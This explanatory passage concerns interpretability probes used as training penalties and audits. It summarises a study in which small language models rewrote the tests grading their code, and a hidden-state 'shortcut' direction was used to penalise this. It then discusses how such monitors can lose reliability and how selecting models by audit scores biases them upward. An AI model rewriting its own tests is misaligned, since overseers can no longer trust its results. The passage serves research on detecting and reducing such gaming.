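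An internal reading can still be useful in training if something else measures the result. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded their work. A "shortcut" direction in the hidden states, which the researchers found using sentences unrelated to programming, separated cheating attempts from honest ones very well. They then reduced the reward of attempts that scored high on it. (Their formula reads the score at the end of the prompt, where all attempts in a group would score the same and the penalty would vanish, so the code presumably reads it elsewhere.)

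Wu and Tang judged the method by behaviour, counting how often the trained models rewrote the tests when they could and measuring programming success separately with the tests locked. With the better version of the penalty, cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in another, and both solved more problems without cheating. A low shortcut score alone could not have shown these changes in behaviour. Wu and Tang also checked that the direction stayed stable during ordinary training and during training that led to cheating. They don't report the same check for models trained with the penalty, so the direction may no longer be a reliable monitor for those models.

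Using an audit to choose between models can also make its results unreliable, even if no gradient passes through the audit. Suppose 20 versions of the robot all have a true probe accuracy of 80%, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 86% on average. The engineer should therefore use one set of hazards to choose λ and the final checkpoint, and a separate set with its own labels and probe for the audit. If a poor audit result leads to changes in the robot, the next version needs to be audited on a new set of hazards.
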